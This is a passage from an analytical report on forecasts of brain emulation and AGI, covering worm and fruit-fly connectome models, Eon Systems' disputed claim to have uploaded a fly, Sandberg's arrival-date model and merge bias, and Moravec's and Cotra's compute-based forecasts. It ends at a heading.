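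The dates support the second reading, at least for the early years. Scientists first used optogenetics in worms in 2005. Much brighter calcium indicators and faster microscopes for living tissue arrived between 2013 and 2015, after Dalrymple had given up. A method for colour-coding individual neurons followed in 2021, and the large map of signals in 2023. A modeller in 1998 or 2004, however talented or well funded, had almost no way to obtain the missing values.

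Neglect is a weaker explanation for the last few years, because the tools have existed, although nobody has paid for a project that combines them at scale. Better measurements have also made the problem look harder by showing how much signalling bypasses the wiring. Neglect and scientific difficulty each explain part of the delay. Whichever explains more, a forecast has to allow for projects running out of money as well as for difficult science, and Dalrymple's 99.8% left almost no room for either.

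Kaufman's estimate of 350 years doesn't follow from the delay. He assumes that the effort grows in proportion from worm to human. One reader objected that most of the Human Genome Project's work went into developing the right methods, after which progress was fast. Another suspected that the main difficulty lies in the complexity of single cells. If so, researchers will emulate the worm only when they are already fairly close to emulating larger brains. The record fits this view better than the idea that size is the main obstacle, since even the smallest brain has been hard to emulate. If this view is right, the gap between worm and human could be shorter than Kaufman thought, and we should not expect a worm emulation to give us decades of warning. The difficulty of recording large brains is still a reason to expect a longer gap.

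Research on the worm has also not settled Hanson's hypothesis that one can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. Nobody has measured how each of the worm's neurons responds to its neighbours, so whether such local rules are enough remains untested. The evidence from the worm does count against a more convenient version of the hypothesis, in which the connectome provides most of the information and modellers can fill in the rest with standard values. Because neuropeptides travel, a neuron's "neighbours" must also include cells it has no synapses with.

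### Plans to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues propose to test the hypothesis directly, by measuring how each neuron's output depends on its inputs and on the worm's internal state. They would breed worms in which a few random neurons respond to light, then paralyse the worms and image them ten at a time. A flash of light would activate those neurons while a microscope recorded the rest. After many experiments, a machine-learning model would estimate the input-output rule of every neuron, and the researchers would connect the rules to a simulated body. For the project to succeed, a group of perhaps 1,000 slightly different virtual worms would have to react to any stimulation as a group of real worms does.

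The plan needs surprisingly little recording time. Haspel and colleagues estimate about 900,000 seconds, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. This is 250 hours, though they give it as 250 days. One automated setup could handle about 50,000 worms a year, so 900 would take about a week. The 900,000-second estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how complicated the neurons turn out to be.

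Haspel and colleagues also say that a year's work on one setup would be enough to measure the effects of all pairwise stimulations. This looks optimistic for their design. If each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of responding to light, then in the average worm both neurons respond in only about two of the roughly 45,000 possible pairs. A year of experiments would then cover each pair about twice on average and miss around a tenth of them by chance. Running several setups in parallel would solve this. It would be harder to show that rules measured in paralysed worms also hold in crawling ones, though the researchers could check their model against existing recordings of moving animals.

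Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding, who both worked on that proposal, have since extended it. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), they point out that the existing data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different worms and are hard to combine. They want to stimulate each worm, record its activity, and then map the molecules and wiring of the same animal. They would test the resulting model by, for instance, removing an ion channel from it and comparing it with a worm genetically edited in the same way. Körding and colleagues suggest using the worm to find out whether adding molecular detail to the connectome improves predictions.

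None of these proposals has a published budget or completion date. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives the closest estimate, which is that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and that such models could arrive within the decade. Emulating a worm should cost less than emulating a fly or a fish. In May 2026 the Allen Institute likewise said that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function in the next several years.

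The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were much less hopeful, with a median date of 2045 for the worm. Both sides could be right, because they describe slightly different achievements. The survey's standard was behaviour indistinguishable from the original worm's. Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their minimum goals because it is too slow to study in short recordings, so their virtual worm could crawl, feed and lay eggs convincingly and still fail Kaufman's test.

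## The fly, learning, and what counts as a successful emulation

A wiring diagram has been more useful in the fruit fly than in the worm. Researchers built a model from little more than the fly's connectome, and it correctly predicted how particular neurons affect feeding and grooming. In March 2026 a startup connected this model to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Neuroscientists objected that much of the behaviour came from the body software. The model also cannot learn. Whether the announcement was right depends partly on what counts as an emulation, which forecasters have rarely defined.

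### Predicting behaviour from the wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. All of them are identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which rest at −52 millivolts, fire at −45 and then reset. When one fires, each neuron it connects to receives a push 1.8 milliseconds later:

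push = ± (number of synapses between the two) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign depends on the neurotransmitter the first neuron releases, which software predicts from the microscope images. A push fades within milliseconds, and the receiving neuron's voltage follows it only partly. Under the model's equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act at once. Shiu and colleagues had to choose only one value themselves, the 0.275. They took the rest from earlier work and did not train the model on any behaviour.

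A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

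| Model's prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Extends | 10 | 1 |
| Does not extend | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95%, but always predicting "does not extend" would have been right 87% of the time, because most types have no effect. A better measure is how well the model picked out the types that do have an effect. It found 10 of the 14, with one false alarm.

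Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way. In the grooming circuit, one group of touch-sensitive neurons has 103 synapses onto a particular neuron, and another group has 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly activate that neuron, and imaging confirmed this.

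Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without the proboscis experiment. The model did worst with inhibitory neurons, because its neurons are silent until stimulated and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also failed on a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides. The researchers chose feeding and grooming because the inputs and outputs of these behaviors were already well known, so the 91% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model would predict navigation or courtship.

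### Eon's virtual fly

Philip Shiu, who led this work, is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the company's virtual fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), a thread posted on X on 8 March. A video showed the fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating, alongside an animation of its brain activity.

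Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, was more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate sensory neurons in the 2024 brain model. Software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and turns it into simple commands. NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that other researchers had built, carries out the commands, and its movements change what the fly senses next.

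| Behaviour | Contribution of the brain model | Contribution of the body software |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Signals for speed and turning | Coordinated leg movements |
| Grooming | Signal to start | Foreleg movements |
| Feeding | Firing of MN9 | Proboscis movement |

Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. They used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and describe the visual activity in the model as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour. They also left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into movements. This is a large omission. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly's whole nervous system that challenges the idea of central control,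 because local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour.

The LessWrong post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video, by making the body groom when dusty, feed on contact with sugar and otherwise walk. Shuffling the connections, as in the 2024 study, would be one way to answer this objection, but Eon's account reports no such test on the embodied fly.

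Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point with a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly body controlled by a model of the worm's connectome. The team linked the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, and the sphinx learned to walk. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus says that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly might also produce a walking fly. According to the article, Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, but the company's account describes hand-set connections and body controllers trained to imitate real flies.

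The sphinx is most relevant to models that do rely on such training. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used deep reinforcement learning to train a network with the fly's wiring to move a virtual body, and the network performed stably on several tasks. Such a network has to outperform one with scrambled wiring and the same training before we can conclude that the wiring matters.

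Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly but never defined the measure. The number matches the share of correct predictions in the 2024 study and probably comes from there. If so, it describes a brain model without a body and does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

A figure of 95% also circulated, with at least two meanings. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* applies it to the earlier model's predictions of motor behaviour, which fits the proboscis experiment. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* applies it to the match between the firing of virtual and real neurons, and attributes this to Eon. The 2024 study does not support this much stronger claim. Shiu and colleagues wrote that the model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

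Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge relayed experts' criticisms, but said that there are "different levels" of upload (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and is president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

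The Verge also reported that Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. The company will almost certainly miss this date if the emulation has to use a real mouse's wiring, since even the optimistic forecasts put the first mouse connectome in 2029 or later.

### Why these models cannot learn

The connection strengths in the fly model never change, so nothing that happens to the virtual fly has a lasting effect on it. A real brain changes on several timescales at once.

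| Timescale | What changes | In the 2024 fly model? |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Yes |
| Tenths of a second to minutes | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | No |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken more lastingly | No |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear | No |

It is easy to program a model to change its connections, but hard to find the rules that a real brain follows, which also depend on sleep, hormones and other chemical signals. Small mistakes in these rules can add up. If a rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% each day and nothing corrected it, the synapse would be almost 38 times its correct strength after a year.

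A connectome cannot reveal these rules because it shows each synapse only once. A medium-sized synapse might have been growing, shrinking or stable when the animal died, and the tissue no longer exists to check again. To work out the rule, researchers need to measure the same synapse before and after known activity. In living animals, they can follow a small sample of synapses near the brain's surface for weeks, but with little molecular detail. They can also measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons do not receive the signals they would in a behaving animal. Comparing trained animals with untrained ones is of limited help because wiring differs between individuals even without training.

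A scan might still preserve old memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that people keep their long-term memories through surgery in which deep cooling stops the brain's electrical activity. In animals, drugs that block the production of new proteins disrupt a memory if given around the time of training, but not six or more days later. Both findings suggest that established memories are stored in stable structures. An emulation could therefore have a person's memories but be unable to form new ones.

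In their survey, 70.5% of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But most also said that reading out a memory would, in at least some cases, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules, which a connectome alone would not provide.

The respondents also estimated what would be possible in theory with a perfectly preserved animal brain.

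| What might be possible | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| An emulation that reproduces the animal's memory-related behaviour, using recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
| The same emulation, using recordings from the animal's own brain | 62% |

Answers to the question about decoding clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people held a view near the median. People who want to be uploaded can take little comfort from the higher probability for an animal with its own recordings, because nobody knows how to record every neuron in a living human brain.

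### Criteria for success

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by how a model is built and treat its accuracy as a separate question. They rate features such as wiring, types of neuron, plasticity and chemical signalling on scales, and a model must meet minimum requirements to count as an emulation. The 2024 fly model uses a real connectome and includes about 91% of the brain's neurons, just over the 90% they require of a "whole brain" model. But it has no plasticity and no neuromodulation (chemical signals that adjust whole circuits), so it sits at the bottom of both scales.

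One way to measure a model's accuracy is to test how well it predicts brain activity that its developers did not use to build it. ZAPBench, a benchmark based on recordings from a larval zebrafish, gives a model a stretch of activity and scores its prediction of what came next. Researchers are still mapping the same fish's wiring, and when they finish, they will be able to test whether the map improves the predictions. A high score alone would not distinguish an emulation from a simulation.

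Perturbation tests are harder to pass by imitation. Researchers switch neurons on or off in both the model and the animal and compare the effects, as in the 2024 fly study. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says researchers should also check whether activity inside the model follows known biological patterns, such as the rhythms that drive movement. Behaviour is the easiest criterion for the public to judge, but it can mislead when the body software produces much of it, as in Eon's video.

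The same work on the fly passes some of these tests and fails others.

| Criterion | Result for the fly | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the brain's neurons, with real wiring | 127,400 of about 139,000 neurons | Hit |
| Correct response to switching neurons on or off | 91% of tested predictions correct | Hit for feeding and grooming |
| Correct prediction of a resting brain's activity | Model is silent without input | Miss |
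| Several recognisable behaviours in a virtual body | Walks, grooms and eats | Hit, with much help from the body software |
| Behaviour indistinguishable from a real fly's | Does not fly or escape from threats | Miss |
| Learning and memory | Connections never change | Miss |

This makes forecasts hard to score. Schons predicted an accurate emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's, between 2029 and 2034. Eon achieved one in March 2026 by Andregg's standard, years ahead of schedule, but the milestone is still far off by the stricter standard in the neuroscientists' survey. Anyone who accepted the 2014 reports of a worm's mind in a robot would have to count Dalrymple's 99.8% prediction as correct. A very strict standard can also distort the record, because a forecast would count as missed if the emulation was convincing but had one minor flaw.

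Andregg may be right that uploading comes in degrees. But by that standard, according to the LessWrong post, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload, and so is any other model that uses real wiring. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing a specific test for uploading along with the predicted date.

Kaufman's proposal for worms would also be a good test for flies, since flies can learn to associate a smell with food or an electric shock. Researchers would need a separate connectome for every animal. Proofreading the male fly's connectome took 44 person-years, so ten flies would take 440 at that rate. Better software should reduce this, as would mapping only the mushroom body, the part of the brain where flies store memories of smells.

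### Models trained on recordings

Other researchers are trying to model the human brain without mapping its wiring. In November 2026, Stanford University announced that it will train an AI model, a "digital twin" of the human brain, on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Collecting the data will take five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and the university has not disclosed the amount.

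Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says volunteers will watch and describe scenes, among other tasks, while their brains are scanned. In separate sessions, a powerful MRI scanner will locate activity to within about a millimetre, and another scanner will measure the brain's magnetic fields with millisecond timing. The team will test its model of the brain on experimental conditions left out of training and compare it with simpler models. This is a sensible way to judge predictions, and a model that passed could help doctors choose treatments for brain disorders.

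The Stanford team hopes that combining both kinds of recording with data on behaviour will produce a model detailed enough to rival recordings from inside the brain. The model would still be a simulation, and because both scanners blend the activity of many neurons, even a close match would be weak evidence about the circuits, as with the Fudan model.

The project will collect an average of only 140 hours of recordings per person. Like the language model trained on a diary, the twin would have to invent any memory that never came up in the scanner. Shiu's suggestion to call Eon's fly a "digital twin" adds to the confusion, because the term would then cover both a model built from a connectome and one that contains no connectome. If Stanford finishes its twin in the early 2030s, some headlines will probably call it a digital copy of the human brain, but it would not fulfil any of the forecasts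 of human emulation.

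## How separate estimates combine into an arrival date

A forecaster with separate dates for computers, scanning and neuroscience has to combine them into one arrival date. The latest of the three is usually too early, because every date is uncertain and a delay in any one area delays the emulation. Sandberg's 2014 model accounts for this by drawing the dates at random many times. Its median for the first human emulation is 2064, but this depends heavily on guesses about the future price of computing and when large-scale research will begin.

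### Inside Sandberg's model

The model generates 100,000 imaginary futures, each from six random draws. The standard deviations in the table measure spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

| What the model draws | How it varies |
|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | Centred on detailed electrophysiology (about level 5), standard deviation of one level |
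| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | A curve fitted to a random resample of past data, which eventually levels off |
| Start of brain-scale research | Any time in the next 30 years (2014 to 2044) |
| Years from that start to a successful human scan | Mean 10, standard deviation 10 |
| Years from that start to a way of turning scans into working models | Standard deviation 30 |

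The level of detail, the budget and the price curve together give the date when a project can afford the hardware. Emulation arrives when everything is ready:

arrival date = max(hardware date, start + scanning time, start + neuroscience time)

Suppose one run draws level 5, a budget of $32 million (the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale), a start in 2030, 12 years for scanning and 25 for neuroscience. If the price of computing follows the 2008 roadmap's commodity trend, $32 million will buy enough computing in about 2058. The scan is ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2055, so hardware is the bottleneck and the emulation arrives in about 2058. If neuroscience took 35 years instead, it would arrive in 2065.

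Sandberg based the ten years for scanning on the Human Genome Project. If a draw comes out negative, the model drops the minus sign, so about a quarter of runs finish the first human scan within five years of starting. That looks optimistic, since Wellcome allowed five years just to image a mouse brain. Sandberg doubted that anyone could make a real estimate for neuroscience, because researchers will learn which past projects resemble this one only after solving much of the problem. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution.

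### What the model found

Sandberg ran the model on two sets of historical computer data, one by Koh and Magee and one by Nordhaus. He also tried a plain exponential curve that never levels off.

| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of arrivals | By 2053 | By 2047 | By 2101 |
| Median | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters of arrivals | By 2080 | By 2074 | By 2129 |
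| Runs in which hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% | None |
| Hardware ready last | 56% | 32% | Most runs |
| Neuroscience ready last | 35% | 51% | Few runs |
| Scanning ready last | 8% | 17% | Few runs |

In the main run, on the Koh and Magee data, emulation had only a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040. On the Nordhaus data the chance was 10%.

All these dates leave out the simulations in which emulation never arrives. If we count them, the main run gives emulation a 40% chance by 2064 and reaches 50% only in the early 2070s. The Nordhaus run, which is more pessimistic about computers, gives it a 37% chance by 2074 and never reaches 50%. When those simulations are left out, its median date is five years earlier than the main run's, largely because the model has discarded the cases with the slowest hardware.

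Using the exponential curve moves the median by 51 years. The curve follows the long-run trend in computing but misses the faster progress after 2000. The commodity trend has roughly held since 2008 and gives about 2058 for a typical level and budget, so the exponential curve's median of 2115 is probably too late.

The model may also overstate how often hardware is the last requirement to be met. If a human brain needs only 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, as the newer five-compartment estimate has it, $32 million would buy enough computing power in about 2038, and neuroscience would usually be the bottleneck. The worm also suggests that hardware is less often the limit, since computers have long been fast enough to simulate it.

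Which requirement is met last affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, Sandberg expects researchers to emulate small animals long before they can afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps while most people think the field is stuck. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run many copies of an emulation at once.

### The latest of several dates

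Suppose uploading has three independent requirements, and a forecaster gives each an even chance of being ready by 2045. The chance that all three are ready by then is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. For an even chance of having all three, each needs a 79% chance of being ready. If each date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, that happens in about 2053. A forecaster who gave 2045 as the date for uploading would be about eight years too early, even if the estimate for each requirement was right.

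A milestone that depends on several tasks is less likely to be on time than any one of them, which project planners call merge bias. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal projects, warns about it in *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*. If two independent tasks each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, both do so only 36% of the time, and three do so 22% of the time. The GAO gives the example of a Coast Guard ship with 57 tasks leading into one delivery milestone, for which the programme's review had listed a single risk. Even if the tasks were independent and each had a 99% chance of being on time, all 57 would be on time only 56% of the time.

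The calculation changes if the requirements tend to run early or late together. In *JCL in a Nutshell*, a conference talk on scheduling, Druker (2010) gives the example of two people driving separately to dinner, each with a 50% chance of being on time. If their journeys are unrelated, both are on time 25% of the time. Traffic and weather affect both drivers, though, and with a correlation of 0.5 the chance that both are on time rises to 33%. If they share a car, it is 50%.

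This table extends the uploading example to more requirements, each with a median of 2045 and a standard deviation of 10 years.

| Requirements | All ready by 2045, independent | Joint median, independent | All ready by 2045, correlation 0.5 | Joint median, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2045 | 50% | 2045 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2053 | 25% | 2051 |
| 5 | 3% | 2056 | 17% | 2053 |
| 20 | One in a million | 2063 | 5% | 2058 |

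The 2008 roadmap listed twenty capabilities that mind uploading requires. Treating them as independent would make arrival by 2045 look almost impossible, while assuming a moderate correlation gives it a 5% chance. A sceptic can make almost any date look absurd by splitting the work into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities, so the correlation needs as much thought as the dates for individual capabilities.

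For tasks that different people do on different components, Druker suggests a correlation of 0.25. This seems about right for chipmakers and neuroscientists, who have little to do with each other. Scanning and neuroscience should be more strongly correlated, because they share funders and better scans help neuroscientists. Sandberg's model links them only through their common start date, though he suggested adding feedback between the two.

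Early dates are still risky when tasks are correlated. The GAO points out that when several tasks depend on the same thing, such as the maturity of a technology, a project can turn out very short or very long. If funders lose interest in brain emulation, for example, scanning and neuroscience will both be late.

### A start date that keeps moving

Several connectomics projects were already running in 2014, but Sandberg used "the start of research" to mean a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Nobody has clearly begun such an effort for the human brain. Schons was still calling for a concerted effort to industrialise the work in Asimov Press in 2026. Stanford's digital twin project does not count because its scanners cannot show synapses.

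Sandberg's forecast has not failed on this point, because the model put the chance that research would not have started by 2026 at 60%. But anyone who reruns the model now has to decide what "the next 30 years" means.

| Version | Possible start | Average start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2014–2044 | 2029 | |
| Rerun in 2026, keeping the 2044 limit | 2026–2044 | 2035 | 6 years later |
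| Rerun in 2026 with a new 30-year window | 2026–2056 | 2041 | 12 years later |

Keeping the original 30-year limit means treating 2044 as a real deadline. Renewing the window each year delays the expected start by a year, so the expected wait never gets shorter. Neither choice is obviously wrong. The model includes no justification for choosing 30 years, and if nothing has made a start more likely since 2014, the wait may well be as long as it was then.

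If scanning and neuroscience both take 12 years longer, the arrivals in which one of them comes last, 43% of those in the main run, move by the full 12 years. Arrivals in which hardware comes last move only if the delay makes scanning or neuroscience last instead. The average arrival date therefore moves by at least five years (0.43 × 12) and at most twelve. On the Nordhaus data, where hardware comes last less often, it moves by at least eight.

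If the research started with the BRAIN CONNECTS programme in 2023, earlier than the model's average start date, adding ten years for scanning gives a scanned human brain in 2033. But by then BRAIN CONNECTS plans to have only the infrastructure for a mouse connectome, and *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* calls the human connectome "a more distant goal". So either the research has not started, or ten years is too short.

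### Requirements left out

Adding a requirement to the formula can never make the date earlier, so omitting one either makes the forecast too early or has no effect. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) argues that most emulation forecasts cover only a fraction of the necessary technologies, and that the missing ones may include the bottlenecks.

A single slow requirement delays arrival much more than several ordinary ones. Adding a fourth requirement with the same median of 2045 to the three in the example moves the joint median from 2053 to 2055. If the fourth has a median of 2070 instead, the joint median becomes about 2070, and the other three hardly affect it. Identifying the slowest technology is therefore useful even when nobody can date it precisely, and Alstott found that forecasters can predict bottlenecks even from noisy estimates.

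Sandberg left out the cost of energy and set no budget for scanning. He also left out computer storage because he expected it to be ready many years before there was enough processing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, however, memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware obstacles.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the processors it used. If other brain models are equally inefficient, estimates of when hardware will be fast enough are about 13 years too early when they use peak speed and the commodity hardware trend. Better software or chips could reduce that delay.

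Feng and colleagues also developed a way to save memory by not storing the synapses. The program generates them at random from a short code, so it can recreate the same ones whenever a neuron fires. An emulation couldn't do this, because its synapses would come from a scan of a real brain and would change as it learned. The synapses in Feng's simulation never change, because the team thought there was too little biological evidence to set the rules for plasticity across a whole brain.

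A more recent forecast, *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025), extended trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomics and large-scale recordings of activity. It projected a cell-level simulation of a mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset (a small monkey) brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later than that. None of the four trends measures how well researchers can infer a synapse's strength from its image or work out how the synapse changes with learning, so the dates are more believable for the simulations Igarashi describes than for emulations.

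### Substitutes and faster research

A forecaster can also be too pessimistic by assuming that only one technology can meet a requirement. For example, expansion microscopy may replace electron microscopes, and inferring how neurons behave from molecular images may replace recording them all. If either of two technologies is enough, the requirement is met when the first one works. If each has a median of 2045 and a standard deviation of 10 years, and they are independent, the median for the first to work is about 2040. If all three requirements had two such routes, the joint median would be about 2046 instead of 2053, and the merge bias would almost disappear.

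Sandberg's model partly allows for substitute technologies, because it dates abilities such as scanning without assuming a particular machine. But substitutes help most when every requirement has one. Several groups are competing to make imaging and proofreading cheaper, but an alternative microscope would not help infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Few groups are working on ways to do that, which Schons considers speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

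AI could speed up work on several requirements at once. It already helps trace and proofread neurons, and it might design experiments or fit models. In a model like Sandberg's, this would shorten both scanning and neuroscience, bringing the arrival date closer until something else became the bottleneck. Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of sequential steps, because chemistry and physics limit how fast much of the tissue work can go. If AI cut the time for neuroscience from 30 years to 10 but scanning still took 20, the wait would fall only from 30 years to 20.

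### Which assumptions have held

Most of the assumptions that have already failed made emulation look closer than it was. The untested ones mainly concern scanning whole brains and turning the scans into working models.

| Assumption | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed budget buys ten times more computing power every 3.7 years | Failed | It has taken about 6.7 years |
| Memory will be ready well before processing speed | Failed | Memory and links between chips now limit large models |
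| The cost of a connectome follows the cost of imaging | Failed | Proofreading became the main cost |
| A connectome and standard values are enough to model a small animal | Failed for the worm, partly held for the fly | The fly model predicts some feeding and grooming but cannot learn |
| A fixed budget buys ten times more computing power every 6.4 years | Held | Prices are close to the trend |
| Imaging and tracing can scale from worms to insects | Held | Several fly connectomes exist |
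| Software can replace most human proofreading in mammals | Untested at full scale | It works on samples, but nobody has finished a mammal's brain |
| Levels 4 to 6 are detailed enough | Untested | Nobody has a validated emulation at any level |
| Brain-scale research on humans starts by 2044 | Not yet due | No clear start so far |
| A human scan takes about ten years from that start | Untested | Nobody has scanned even a whole mouse brain in enough detail |
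| Researchers can infer how synapses and neurons behave from images | Untested | The necessary training data do not exist |
| Researchers can find the rules by which brains learn | Untested | The largest simulations leave lasting plasticity out |

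## How compute-based AGI forecasts work and how they have fared

Compute-based forecasts predict when AGI will arrive by estimating when enough computing power will be affordable. Early ones predicted hardware progress well, but the hardware arrived long before the intelligence they expected from it. The most influential recent forecast, from 2020, put AGI in the 2050s. That now looks much too late, mainly because the forecast assumed slow algorithmic progress (the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance). Its predicted date has not passed, so the evidence against it comes from checking its inputs.

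### Moravec's hardware dates

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina. Computer vision programs detect edges and movement, as the retina does, so he used the computation they require to estimate the retina's computing power, then scaled that up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he arrived at 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

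Both of the machines Moravec predicted arrived early. At the 2008 supercomputer Roadrunner's price per FLOP/s, $10 million bought about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times the 10¹³ that Moravec thought necessary. By 2017, a graphics card that cost about $700 exceeded 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 1998 Moravec raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to meet it in the 2020s. That forecast was about right.

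No computer in 2010 came close to human intelligence, so anyone who read Moravec's 2010 hardware date as a date for AGI was wrong. Moravec had allowed for a delay. In *Robot* (1999), he expected machines to match human reasoning by about 2040, which is still in the future.

Part of the gap arises because Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but a machine that learns must first be trained. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken more than 300 years at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

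### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". The term means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it does 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest counts all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that this anchor ignores every animal except nematode worms, because the rest hardly affect the total.

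Three of the anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimate how much training it would need:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per example × number of examples

The "horizon" is the number of seconds per example, or how long the network acts before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback takes 1,000 seconds instead of one, training takes 1,000 times as much computing.

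| Anchor | What AI training is compared with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback in seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network with feedback in hours to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network with feedback in weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10% |
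| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems have computed | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by her own judgement and kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough. Together, the weights gave a probability for each possible compute requirement, from less than GPT-3 had used to many trillions of times more.

The next step was to estimate how much computing developers would be able to use:

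effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Cotra projected each of the three factors separately. The probability that transformative AI would be affordable in a given year was the total weight she had assigned to the requirements that effective compute would have reached by then. Her median was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it up to 2040.

Cotra spent the least time on algorithms, and wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the best program in 2019 needed 44 times less computing than a 2012 program to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 1.3-fold a year, because she argued that researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for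 a system that does not exist yet. She added that some readers would want to adjust the figure upward instead.

### Davidson's feedback loop

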